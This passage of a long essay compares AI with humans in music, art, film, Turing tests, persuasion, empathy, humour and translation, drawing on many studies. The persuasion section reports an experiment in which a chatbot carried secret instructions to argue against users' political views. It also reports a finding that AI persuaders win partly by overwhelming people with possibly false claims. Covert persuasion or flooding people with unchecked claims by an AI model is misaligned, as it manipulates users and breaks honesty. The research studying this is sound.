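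All these studies used models that are now old. Suno had reached version 6 by September 2026, when *YuE2* (2026) compared a new song generator with six commercial ones. When the new generator could choose the best of eight attempts, expert listeners preferred it overall to Suno v4.5 and were almost evenly split between it and v5, but they preferred Suno v6. The study compared only AI systems, but it suggests that Suno has improved, and all three of these versions are newer than v3 and v3.5, which beat Jamendo's musicians.

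AI has probably passed independent musicians on short instrumental clips, if the measure is what young streaming listeners prefer. The evidence on whole songs with vocals is much weaker, and none of these tests included the best recording artists. A blind comparison with famous artists would be hard to arrange because listeners recognise their songs and voices, and the artists have little reason to take part. It would need unreleased recordings, preferably by singers whose voices the listeners don't know.

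### AI songs on the charts

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's digital sales chart for country songs. RTÉ called it the first AI track to top a US chart. According to DW, AI generated the instrumental parts, the vocals and the singer's image.

That chart counts only paid downloads in one genre, and few people still buy downloads. Press reports at the time put the winning total at about 3,000 sales in a week, worth roughly $3,000. Billboard's main chart, the Hot 100, combines streams, radio play and sales, and reaching the top usually takes tens of millions of streams in a week. "Walk My Walk" also had millions of plays on Spotify, so it had an audience, but its number one position is weak evidence of how large that audience was.

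Xania Monet, another virtual singer, has had gospel and R&B singles on the charts. One of them entered a Billboard radio chart in late 2025, which is somewhat better evidence of appeal because radio stations had to choose to play it. But Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs. Monet's success, like Kamome Ashizawa's prizewinning story, is therefore not a win for AI alone, particularly as listeners may have responded mainly to the lyrics.

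### Uploads and listening

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI music people upload and how much they play. Its detector looks for traces that the main generators leave in the sound. The table combines Deezer's figures from 2025 with those in its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

| Fully AI-generated music on Deezer | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
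| New tracks per day | about 50,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of daily uploads | 34% | more than 50% on peak days |
| Share of all streams | about 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams that were fraudulent | up to 70% | up to 85% (figure for 2025) |

In January 2025, AI tracks made up 10% of uploads to Deezer. By November 2026, Deezer was telling Reuters that they made up more than half of daily uploads, without mentioning peak days (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). These figures exclude tracks that people made with some help from AI, which are harder to detect. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) gives a broader estimate, that nearly 40% of new releases were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The people submitting these releases had labelled about a third of them as human-made.

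Fraudsters upload songs and have automated accounts play them to collect royalties. Deezer excludes these plays when it calculates payments. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

If 85% of plays of AI tracks are fraudulent, genuine listening to them makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. The same calculation for November 2025, using a fraud rate of 70%, gives 0.15%. The share of genuine listening may therefore have tripled in a year or hardly grown. Both fraud rates are upper limits, so the true shares of genuine listening could be higher.

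These shares are far below the roughly 20% of sales that AI had reached among self-published genre novels. Price may be part of the reason. A publisher can sell an AI novel for less than a human one, but a streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever songs they play, so the listener saves nothing when AI makes a song much cheaper for the person uploading it. The saving matters more when a business chooses the music, as it does for an advertisement or a relaxation app.

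AI songs reach many people in small amounts. Deezer (2026) found that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In its second Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The survey covered a different group of people, and one track may be a small part of a large collection, but some listeners are evidently keeping AI songs without knowing it.

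Most people say they object to this. In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 60% of streaming users wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. Respondents were more tolerant of AI as a tool. While 54% would find it unacceptable for a favourite artist to let AI create a full track with little human involvement, 45% would accept the artist using it to produce, mix or master a recording.

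What people say about AI music can be a poor guide to how they hear it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies in which 88% of people said they preferred human music, but within a minute of pressing play they rated an AI song as highly as one labelled human-made. They were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse the AI music. Deezer plans to add a switch that removes AI songs from users' search results. In the new survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such songs, and it will be useful to see how many do.

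### What a small share of listening shows

AI songs are half of the uploads to Deezer, and hardly anyone plays them. These figures don't imply that the songs are bad, as an example of an invented service with round numbers shows.

Suppose the service has 100 million older human tracks. Over two years it adds 50 million new human tracks and 50 million AI tracks, so AI accounts for half of the uploads. Users play a billion tracks a day. AI tracks get 2% of these plays, or 20 million, of which 85% are fraudulent, leaving 3 million genuine plays. For simplicity, assume that all plays of human tracks are genuine and that a quarter of them, 245 million, go to the new tracks.

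| What one compares | Daily plays per human track | Daily plays per AI track | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks, including fraudulent plays | 6.5 | 0.40 | 16 times |
| All tracks, genuine plays only | 6.5 | 0.06 | 109 times |
| New tracks only | 4.9 | 0.06 | 82 times |
| New tracks, without the top 1% of human ones | 0.49 | 0.06 | 8 times |
| The same, without plays from recommendations | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4 times |

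The fourth row assumes that 90% of plays of new human music go to the most popular 1% of tracks. That leaves 24.5 million plays for the other 49.5 million tracks. The last row assumes that half of those plays come from recommendations and playlists. This would matter on Deezer because the company keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of recommendations, editorial playlists and charts.

These steps reduce the human lead from 109 times to 4 times without any assumption about how good the songs are. The last two rows favor AI because they remove the human hits but keep any AI hits. They compare AI songs with ordinary human songs, most of which hardly anyone plays either.

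The remaining gap could have several causes. People may have tried the AI songs and disliked them, or they may never have come across them. A band has friends, concerts and followers to bring in its first listeners, while someone who uploads 5,000 AI tracks probably promotes none of them. Average plays per track are also a poor guide to the best AI songs. If the uploaders added another 50 million tracks that nobody played, plays per AI track would halve without any existing song getting worse.

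The example does show that AI has not taken a large share of the audience, which is evidence against the claim that people now prefer AI music to human music in general. A better test of quality would put AI songs and songs by unknown human artists in the same playlists and count how often listeners skip, finish, save and replay each. A streaming service could easily run this test. Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, which makes its figures much less informative about what listeners would choose.

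### Pictures

Viewers had trouble telling computer pictures from human ones long before today's image models. In the 1960s the engineer Michael Noll programmed a computer to imitate *Composition with Lines*, an abstract painting by Piet Mondrian. Figueiredo and colleagues recall that people often could not tell which picture was the computer's. Noll's viewers also tended to prefer the computer's picture. But the painting consists of short black bars on a white background, so it was unusually easy for a computer to imitate.

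In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a much broader test with about 11,000 readers. He mixed AI pictures with human works that ranged from Renaissance paintings to modern digital art, and asked readers to tell them apart. The typical reader got about 60% right. Professional artists did a little better, at about 66%. The two pictures readers most often chose as their favourite were both by AI, even among people who said they strongly disliked AI art.

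Alexander had picked attractive AI pictures and left out those with obvious mistakes, so the test was closer to comparing a person with good taste using AI with a selection of human artists. His readers are also unusually interested in AI. The artists' result shows how well experts can spot AI pictures, not whether they would rank them above those of the best living painters.

The result was similar for photographs. In 2025 Microsoft published the results of an online quiz in which about 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They were right 62% of the time. Some of the AI images came from older models, and images from current models are probably harder to detect.

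Photography competitions have shown that professional judges can mistake AI images for photographs and photographs for AI images. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture, then revealed how he had made it and refused the prize. The following year Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of another competition and won an award, which the organisers withdrew after he told them it was real. Eldagsen's win is evidence that an AI image can compete with good photographs, but not that AI did so unaided, because he directed the process and chose the result.

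The amount of human work behind an AI picture varies widely. Jason Allen, who won the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, said he had tried at least 624 prompts in the image generator Midjourney and then edited the result. Someone else might type one sentence and keep the first picture. A comparison that groups both as "AI art" can't measure how much of the quality came from the model.

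### Film

Human selection matters even more in film, because the shots have to fit together. *Air Head*, a 2024 short film about a man with a balloon for a head, was an early showpiece for OpenAI's video model Sora. Its makers, the Canadian group shy kids, said they generated roughly 300 times as much footage as they used. Sora kept changing the balloon's colour and sometimes put a face on it, so they had to correct shots by hand. They also wrote the story, edited the film and supplied the narrator's voice.

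Newer models are better at keeping a character the same from shot to shot, and several now produce speech and sound along with the picture. Yet when Coca-Cola remade its Christmas advertisement with AI in 2025, the team reportedly generated more than 70,000 clips for about a minute of film, and around 100 people worked on the project. AI generated the footage, but people did most of the directing and editing, including rejecting nearly all of those clips.

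Audiences disagree about the results. Many people online attacked Coca-Cola's first AI Christmas advertisement, in 2024, as soulless. The testing company System1 showed it to ordinary viewers and gave it 5.9 stars, the top of its scale. The critics knew that AI had made it and may have cared more about film crews' jobs than the pictures, so their reaction doesn't show that the advertisement was badly made. But an advertisement only has to be pleasant for a minute, and this one copied an earlier advertisement that viewers already knew and liked.

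Festival prizes for AI films are weak evidence that AI outperforms human filmmakers. The AI Film Festival run by Runway, a company that makes video generators, received about 6,000 entries in 2025, but every entrant had used AI, so winning shows only that a film was better than other AI films. A feature film would be a much harder test, because an audience has to follow the same characters for an hour and a half and care what happens to them.

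## Conversation, persuasion, comfort and humour

People mostly talk, argue, console and joke with people they know, usually out loud. In nearly all the experiments that compare them with AI, strangers type to each other. The Princeton psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in a 2025 Guardian article that this makes the comparison unfair to humans. In Crockett's view, people in such studies have to perform "lifeless simulacra of human tasks", without the faces, voices and relationships that human skill relies on, so AI wins at a reduced, rather machine-like version of the activity.

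Two other psychologists, Inzlicht and Cameron, reply in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts* that much ordinary human contact is now written. People text, email and look for support on forums, and many receive therapy by text or video. Inzlicht and Cameron also think Crockett compares AI with people at their best, although real doctors and friends are often tired or distracted. They grant that AI can't yet compete on touch and physical presence, and that they would probably get more from a beer with a colleague than from ChatGPT.

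The reply to Crockett's objection seems right about things that people already do in writing with strangers, but it does little to support claims about friendship or marriage. The force of the objection therefore depends on whether an experiment had people judge a single response or take part in a real exchange, and on how long the exchange lasted.

### Conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In this game, now called the three-party Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and tries to identify the person. Both witnesses try to seem human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart. A simpler version has only one witness, so the interrogator can't compare a person with a machine. More than 1.5 million people played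 that version online in two-minute chats, and when their partner was a bot, they identified it correctly 60% of the time, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the harder version with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. The researchers gave the models either a short prompt or a longer one. The short prompt told them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The longer one also told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

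The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI to be the human. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with a 15-minute limit, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| AI witness | Time limit | Win rate with students | Win rate with online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 minutes | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 5 minutes | 45% | 65% |
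| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 5 minutes | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 15 minutes | not tested | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | not tested | 17% |

In a test of who was human, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time overall. This was possible because they could only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit that idea better than a particular person does. Some interrogators even picked ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

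The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about facts or reasoning in only 12%. They identified witnesses most accurately when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Lack of knowledge was also one of the better clues that a witness was human, so a model had to avoid displaying much of its knowledge to pass as human.

The models' ability to seem human depended heavily on the persona they were given. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to figure out what that takes.

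Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that all such studies depart from Turing's instructions. Turing didn't require a time limit, and he compared the machine's game with a second one in which a man pretends to be a woman. The machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. The researchers ran 37 games of each kind in New Zealand, without a time limit. Interrogators identified the man in 16 games and the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36.

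I doubt the missing time limit explains GPT-4-Turbo's failure. Game length did not predict accuracy in the New Zealand games, and models still passed in the 15-minute replication. Longer conversations may help judges somewhat, since Llama's win rate with online participants was 65% at five minutes and 56% at fifteen, but that difference could be chance. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt asked for both formal language and frequent grammatical errors. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, so a poor prompt could easily account for the failure.

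Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finland with no time limit and asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt. They expected the model to fail because its training data contain much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

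Colloquial Finnish misled many of the judges. In 23 cases a judge took it as a sign of a human author, but the model had usually written the colloquial answer, and only 2 of those judgments were correct.

Thirty-six games are too few to rule out judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The games also involved less conversation than their length suggests. A judge sent about five questions on average, while also answering someone else's, and the researchers gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could write one of similar length. Segersven and Henttonen recall an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model used the slang well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

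Speech was much harder for the systems of 2025. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had 397 people listen to recorded conversations, most of them under a minute long, and judge whether one of the speakers was human. Listeners judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. For the nine AI systems, the figure ranged from 7% to 31%. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". The test was lenient towards the machines, because the researchers had removed many human recordings with interruptions, which the machines could not imitate. Newer systems may do much better.

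AI has therefore surpassed ordinary people at seeming human to a stranger in a short typed chat. Crockett's complaint about single replies doesn't apply to these live exchanges, although the complaint about missing voices clearly does. But seeming human is a narrow skill, and it doesn't necessarily make someone interesting to talk to. None of these interrogators had to say which conversation they enjoyed more or learned more from.

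### Persuasion

Results on persuasion are clearer, because researchers can ask what people think before and after a conversation. They can also make the comparison fairer by paying the human persuaders for success, which gives them a reason to try.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a ten-question quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while Claude or a person paid for success tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer in a live chat. They gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers gave 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. The lead shrank over repeated interactions, as Claude's influence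 declined and the human persuaders' did not. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, though, with no special talent for persuasion.

A much larger set of experiments used stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then matched each person at random with an AI or a human persuader for a live text chat, without saying which it was. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards people rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

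The human persuaders included random online workers and 87 people who had come through a tournament that began with 1,154. Another 19 were professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

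| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's further lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the main experiments, and none of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

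Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

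Slowing the AI down worked better. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers made one version of the AI wait about as long as a debater and aim for an average of 51 words. Models follow such limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If *E* is the target average, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the new request is

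*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words over the first half of the experiment, the requested length for the second half would be (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words. Under these limits the AI exactly tied the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it gives. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, so AI's advantage comes partly from overwhelming them with claims that may be false.

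This result gives Crockett's objection some support. These were real exchanges, but people type much more slowly than they talk. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. An AI that talks can't go much faster than that if a listener is to follow it. The tie with the slowed AI may therefore be a better guide to a spoken argument than the AI's victory at full speed. The experiment also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaigner could do. However, campaigns already send billions of text messages, and typing speed does matter in those contests.

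A further experiment measured actual donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. These sums are tiny, and the same ratio might not hold for a monthly direct debit. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

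Most of the persuasion wore off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. When the donors received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave.

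All these people had agreed to discuss an assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not. They built their own chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters used it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

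The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions differ. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Velez and colleagues conclude that everyday use offers few openings for persuasion. Even after they added prompts about economic news, 40% of the users in the hidden group never saw basic income mentioned. But this scarcity can't fully explain the small effect, and a passing remark evidently persuades much less than a proper argument. Even if the entire effect fell on the 60% who did see a mention, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

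This experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better over the same eight weeks. A friend or relative might have, because people trust them and raise difficult subjects with them. In typed conversations between strangers, AI has outperformed even expert human persuaders, but these experiments didn't compare it with people's own friends.

### Comfort

Crockett's objection applies best to the early research on empathy, most of which compared single written replies. In 2023 a team led by John Ayers took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions from the public, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Health professionals judged the answers without knowing which ones ChatGPT had written. They preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79% of evaluations and rated 45% of them as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors' answers.

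Crockett doubts that people in distress want "generic written responses from a stranger". Inzlicht and Cameron point out that the people on this forum had asked for exactly that, which is a good answer for this study. The doctors were replying to real questions where they normally replied. But they were unpaid, and their replies averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211, so the study shows that ChatGPT was kinder than busy volunteers but leaves open whether it was kinder than a doctor who had time.

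Later studies mostly agree. *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025) describes a review of 15 studies that compared written replies by AI and by health professionals. In 13 of them, raters found the AI's replies more empathic. But none of the 15 measured harm, such as a missed warning sign, and patients in a consulting room also respond to a doctor's voice and expression, which written replies leave out. Howick thinks AI scored higher because medicine has turned doctors into robots. If so, patients are already partly getting the reduced version of the task that Crockett complains about.

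Trained listeners have not done much better in writing. In 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht compared how AI and crisis-line workers replied to people's written accounts of their experiences. Outside readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones came from AI. But these readers were not the people who needed comforting, and a single reply can't test a crisis worker's main skill, which is keeping a frightened person talking. A reader of Inzlicht and Cameron's essay also commented that asking someone to write an empathic reply tests how well they can perform empathy, which a person could do without feeling any.

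The live charity conversations partly address the complaint about single replies, since participants rated AI as more empathetic after an exchange of about ten minutes. But they were discussing a charity rather than their own troubles, and the AI was compared with canvassers, not counsellors.

People's choices about who comforts them can differ from their ratings of the comfort they receive. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues showed people AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People found the replies more supportive when they believed a person had written them, much like the label effect for stories and songs. They also consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. Joshua Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found that people more often chose to receive empathy from a human, yet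 rated the AI's replies more highly.

That may be rational. Part of the comfort in a friend's sympathy is that the friend spent an evening on it, and a machine's message can't provide that, even if it is better worded. So AI could be better at writing consoling words and still not be what most people want when they are sad.

Therapy allows a stronger test, because researchers can measure whether patients get better. In the best-known trial, published in 2025, a Dartmouth College team tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those who used it, considerably more than in the comparison group. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs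 with a human therapist.

The Therabot trial involved long, real exchanges with people who needed help, so the objection about single replies doesn't apply. However, the comparison group was on a waiting list and received no treatment from the study, so some of Therabot's benefit could have come from the attention or from expecting to improve. The team also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was at risk. The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot is better than waiting, which is the alternative for many people. To show that AI matches therapists, a trial would have to randomly assign similar patients to one or the other and follow them for months.

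### Humour

Written tests suit jokes better than comfort, since a one-line joke is complete on the page. In 2024 Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a group of ordinary people the same three tasks, including inventing a funny meaning for an acronym and finishing a humorous insult. Raters who didn't know the source found ChatGPT funnier than 63% to 87% of the people, depending on the task. In a second experiment, readers found ChatGPT's satirical headlines in the style of *The Onion* about as funny on average as the newspaper's own.

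*The Onion*'s writers are professionals, so the second result is more impressive. But a headline is very short and follows a recognisable formula, which *The Onion* had already invented. Averages are also a poor guide to the quality of the best jokes. In a 2025 experiment, internet memes made entirely by AI were funnier on average than memes that people made alone or with AI's help, but the funniest individual memes came from people.

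Cartoon captions show the same gap between AI and the best humans. Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one, and the public rates the entries. A 2024 study that drew on some 250 million of these ratings found that GPT-4 and Claude wrote worse captions than the top human contestants. But each top caption was the best of thousands of entries. A fairer test would have a model write several thousand captions and choose which one to enter, since recognising the funny one is a large part of the skill.

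In workshops that a Google DeepMind team held around the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in 2023, 20 professional comedians used language models to write material, and many found the results bland and dated. This was not a blind comparison, and comedians have an interest in finding AI unfunny, but they know what makes audiences laugh. All these studies used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence that professionals are still ahead in December 2026. They support only the conclusion that AI had passed the average person at writing short jokes by 2024.

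None of these comparisons had a live audience, and Crockett's objection is most convincing for stand-up comedy. A comedian hears whether a line has worked, waits for the laughter to die down and skips the next joke if the audience has stopped responding. Researchers at Oregon State University had a small robot perform stand-up for live audiences, and the same jokes got a better response with good timing than with bad. But people had written the jokes, so the performances tested only the robot's delivery.

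## Translation and knowledge of different cultures

Most of the stories, arguments and jokes compared so far were in English, with exceptions such as the GPT-4.5 stanzas that Czech readers could not tell from poets' own. AI companies train their models on far more English than any other language, so a result found among English speakers may not hold in a language with little text online, or in a society that few online texts describe.

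### How judges compare translations

The best evidence beyond English comes from translation, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested it every year since 2006. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 test. The organisers collected recent news articles, social media threads, video transcripts and fiction, and picked hard passages where they had enough material. Professional translators and AI systems translated the same texts.

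For most language pairs, a bilingual judge read a passage of about 100 words beside its translation, marked each error as minor or major, and gave the translation a score from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, the judges only classified the errors, and a formula converted these into penalty points.

Scores like these vary a lot from judge to judge. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations out of 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average, so a two- or three-point gap between a person and a machine is meaningful only when averaged over hundreds of passages.

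### Widely and less widely spoken languages

In 2025, WMT compared AI systems with human translations in 15 language pairs. At least one AI system reliably beat the human translation in nine pairs, the human translation reliably beat every system in five, and English to Korean was a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

| Translation, 2025 | Human translator | Best AI system | Judges |
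|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Bilingual workers on an online platform |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Bilingual workers on an online platform |
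| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Bilingual workers on an online platform |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Bilingual workers on an online platform |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | One annotator at a Czech university |

The size of a language explains only part of this. Gemini did very well in Bhojpuri, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers but little text online, while people beat it in Japanese. People and machines both scored so low in Maasai that the scores can't show who translates better. AI systems asked for Maasai often answered in Swahili, an unrelated language, and many of those asked for Egyptian Arabic produced formal standard Arabic.

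The choice of judges may matter as much as the language. Professional translators, or a mix of translators and linguists, judged six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first or tied for first in five of them. It did so in only one of the other nine. The languages and translators also differed, so this doesn't prove that professionals see merits that others miss. But it resembles the experiment with fifty authors, in which trained writers preferred human prose to the prompted AI's and general readers did not.

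Some of the judging was also hasty. The two people who judged English-to-Ukrainian translations, where AI won, spent an average of 23 seconds on a passage, about half the time it takes to read 100 words in each language at a normal pace.

Kocmi and colleagues add that their human translations were done by professionals but did not receive the editing that a published book or sworn document does. By 2025, AI had therefore surpassed ordinary commissioned translation in several major languages, as measured by error counts, but this is a lower standard than the work of the best translators with an editor.

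Models have improved since, and the older tests have become too easy for them. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an earlier WMT test as mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 test as much harder. Comparisons with people have also become less reliable. Some of the human translations in the new test may be machine translations that a person has corrected, and many language pairs have no human translation at all (WMT, 2026).

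In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Ahrii Kim, Chanjun Park and Seong-heum Kim used an AI judge to rank the 2026 translations. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft came first or second in all six language pairs that included them. Those that people wrote from scratch ranked between 8th and 20th. People may still improve a machine's draft considerably, while doing worse than machines when they start from nothing. But the AI judge may just favor text that began as AI output, and only human judges can settle which explanation is right.

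The 2025 results give good reason to distrust automatic scores. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, got the highest automatic score in every language pair but one, probably because its developers had trained it to do well on similar scoring programs. Its automatic score was also the highest for Egyptian Arabic, where human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100.

That caution applies to the newest scores, which come from Tencent's tests in November 2026. Each cell in the table gives scores from two AI judging methods.

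| Model | 33 languages, to and from English | 64 less-resourced languages, to and from English | Five minority languages of China, to and from Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 / 91.8 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 / 93.2 | 95.1 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 / 92.3 | 94.1 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 69.8 |

By the first method, the leading models translate the 64 less-resourced languages almost as well as the 33 others. The texts come from a public test set from 2022, so the models may have seen some of them in training. For the minority languages, which include Tibetan and Uyghur, the first method shows a modest drop and the second a very large one, so it is unclear how good these translations are. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher than these three models on the first method, but it was also one of the two judges that determined that score.

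The table has no human baseline. Both methods compare a model's translation with a human reference translation, so they are poorly suited to showing that the model translated better than the human.

A model that translates a language well may still do badly at other tasks in that language. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial differences in results between its 30 languages and between tasks such as reasoning, summarising and open-ended writing. According to TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), leading models did worse than chance on grammar in some of the 30 languages in its new benchmark. This source is a press release, and TrainAI has an interest in finding such gaps because it sells training data.

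### Literary translation

Fiction scored higher than any other kind of text in WMT's 2025 test. The best systems scored above 98 when translating it from English into Chinese and Japanese. But the English text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select the hard ones. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

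In a second review of the Serbian translations, a researcher with experience of human translation marked both errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages in 40 documents. The idiomatic passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini and around 1% for several other systems. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, reached 5.7% but made many grammatical mistakes. Gemini still ranked above the human overall because it made fewer errors.

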